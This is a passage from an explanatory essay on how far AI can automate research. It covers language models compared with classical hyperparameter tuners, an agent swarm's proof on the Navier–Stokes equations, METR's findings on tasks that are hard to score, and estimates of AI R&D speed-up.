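In Cheng and colleagues' survey of 31 doctoral students, designing algorithms took 21.5 percent of a project's time and evaluating them took 20.1 percent. Automating both completely would give a speed-up of $S=1/(1-0.416)\approx1.7$. A tenfold speed-up would require automating 90 percent of the work, including much of the problem formulation, simulator building and writing.

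### Language models against classical tuners

AI research is convenient to score because a training run ends with a number. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used this in autoresearch, a program in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a much smaller model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared this approach with conventional algorithms for tuning numerical settings.

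The model being trained had about 50 million parameters, and each training run lasted five minutes. Every method had 24 hours of training time in each of three trials. The score was the number of bits per byte the trained model needed to encode unseen text, so lower is better. A script picked out 14 settings from the training code, such as the model's depth and its learning rates, and people set their allowed ranges.

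| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | about 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, editing code | Training program | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, a classical tuner | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | Training program | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
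| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

When Qwen could only choose settings, it did worse than random search because it made small changes and soon settled in a narrow region. Two other methods that used Qwen tried more varied settings, but about half of their attempts ran out of memory, even though the model could see which earlier attempts had failed. The classical tuner TPE ran out of memory in only 11 percent of its attempts.

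Letting the model edit code helped a great deal. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus still fell short of TPE, but the two were effectively tied, because the difference was only 0.0002 and each method's scores typically varied by about ten times as much between trials. Opus 4.6 is also no longer among the best models, and it had no tools for reading papers or analysing code.

The best method, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES, which learns from earlier results which regions and combinations of settings are promising. CMA-ES proposes settings for every attempt, but in 30 percent of attempts it passes its proposal and what it has learned to the language model, which can change the settings. In one case, CMA-ES, which had no information about the hardware, proposed processing 133,143 tokens at a time, and the language model changed this to 131,072, a power of two that suits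 the hardware better.

A little of this knowledge may be enough. When a model with only 0.8 billion parameters made 10 percent of the choices, Centaur reached 0.9744, close to its score with Opus, though this version had only two trials. When the 27-billion-parameter model made 80 percent of the choices, the score worsened to 0.9902.

The experiment shows that search can automate part of AI research, and that a method with no knowledge of language can do this part about as well as a strong model. It doesn't follow that the same search would find a better way to build large models. People chose the data, the score and the five-minute limit, and settings that work best in five minutes may not be best for a training run that lasts months.

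### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, the largest known experiment in automated research produced a mathematical proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

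The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, their combined running time would have been about a century. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

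This search was huge by human standards but tiny compared with the number of possible proofs. If every draft had taken 50,000 tokens, the agents could have written only 2.6 million drafts, so they must have had a very good idea of where to look.

The agents also seem to have worked without the graded score that FunSearch needed. Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but it gives no general measure of how close a failed attempt came. OpenAI has not described any such score, so the agents probably had to judge for themselves which partial results were worth pursuing.

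Some of their guidance came from human mathematicians. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce infinite speeds by combining an endless series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Scientific American explains that they used the outside force in the equations, a term most experts left out because they thought it didn't matter. But when they combined the layers, the force lost the smoothness that the prize problem requires. The AI-generated proof overcame this obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

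So the proof depended heavily on inherited insight. It is also evidence that inherited insight will not run out soon, because a strategy that two people had developed over a few years was enough to help AI solve a famous problem. Other fields may have equally promising ideas that nobody has had time to pursue. A useful test would compare AI's success rate on problems where people have recently found a new strategy with its rate on similarly difficult problems where they have not.

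OpenAI's staff guided the search as well. They assigned groups of agents different official versions of the problem, two of which asked for a proof that flows stay smooth and two for a proof that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents also solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution, so they could use it without being trained on it. Later, the staff used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

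Exchanging ideas between groups resembles moving programs between islands in an archive, except that people decided when to exchange the ideas. None of these decisions looks impossible for a model to make. Posing the problem took OpenAI little effort because mathematicians had already stated it precisely in 2000.

OpenAI has published the proof but not the model, the full prompts or any ablations, so we don't know whether a thousand agents would have been enough, whether the messages helped, or whether the agents could have succeeded without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The staff also switched to a further trained version of the model partway through, which makes the effect of the number of agents hard to separate from that of a better model. The lack of solutions to the other problems is little evidence of what the system can't do, because the staff moved agents away from them.

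A dispute over credit adds to the uncertainty. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been using AI to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their approach after hearing about their progress. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem with a completely different method, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used one similar to theirs. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. If such data did help, the system may have drawn on more than the published literature.

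### Tasks that are hard to score

Fully automated research also requires models to do well on tasks where no evaluator can quickly check the answer. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined both these tasks and ones that can be checked quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's plot of the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long people take. In the original plot, this length doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

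Results on tasks that require judgment were weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks but said understanding their abilities would take much more work.

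Designing a useful test is a kind of formulation, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and how. METR's result is therefore more direct evidence of a human bottleneck than anything in the AlphaEvolve experiments. But the result applies only to the models of late 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly in general, so the bottleneck may not last.

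Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the gap. It works best when a computer can check each answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress in these areas has recently accelerated, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

The choice of a research direction eventually gets a kind of score, but this can take months or years. A search with five-minute tests can run 288 tests a day on one machine, while projects that take three months to assess allow only four attempts a year if run one at a time. More computers can run more projects in parallel, but they can't shorten the wait for a slow result. When feedback is this slow, choosing well at the start matters far more than being able to try again.

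### From faster research to automated researchers

Measuring AI's effect on research directly avoids some of the uncertainty of inferring it from program search. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear score and METR had already chosen the goal, so the result provides little evidence about formulation.

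METR also studied research at Anthropic as a whole and estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

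This is evidence against an imminent shortage of ideas, at least in AI research. But outsiders can't properly assess it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project found the estimate convincing enough to shorten their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly define that milestone as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their argument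 rests on the measured pace of AI development and doesn't depend on whether evolutionary search involves insight.

A speed-up of 1.7 times is also about what one would expect from Cheng and colleagues' survey if AI took over designing and evaluating solutions while people did everything else. The two figures come from different kinds of research, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, progress can speed up this much while people still choose the problems. If people keep choosing them, and this takes a tenth of the original working time, research can become at most ten times as fast, however much computing power the search has.
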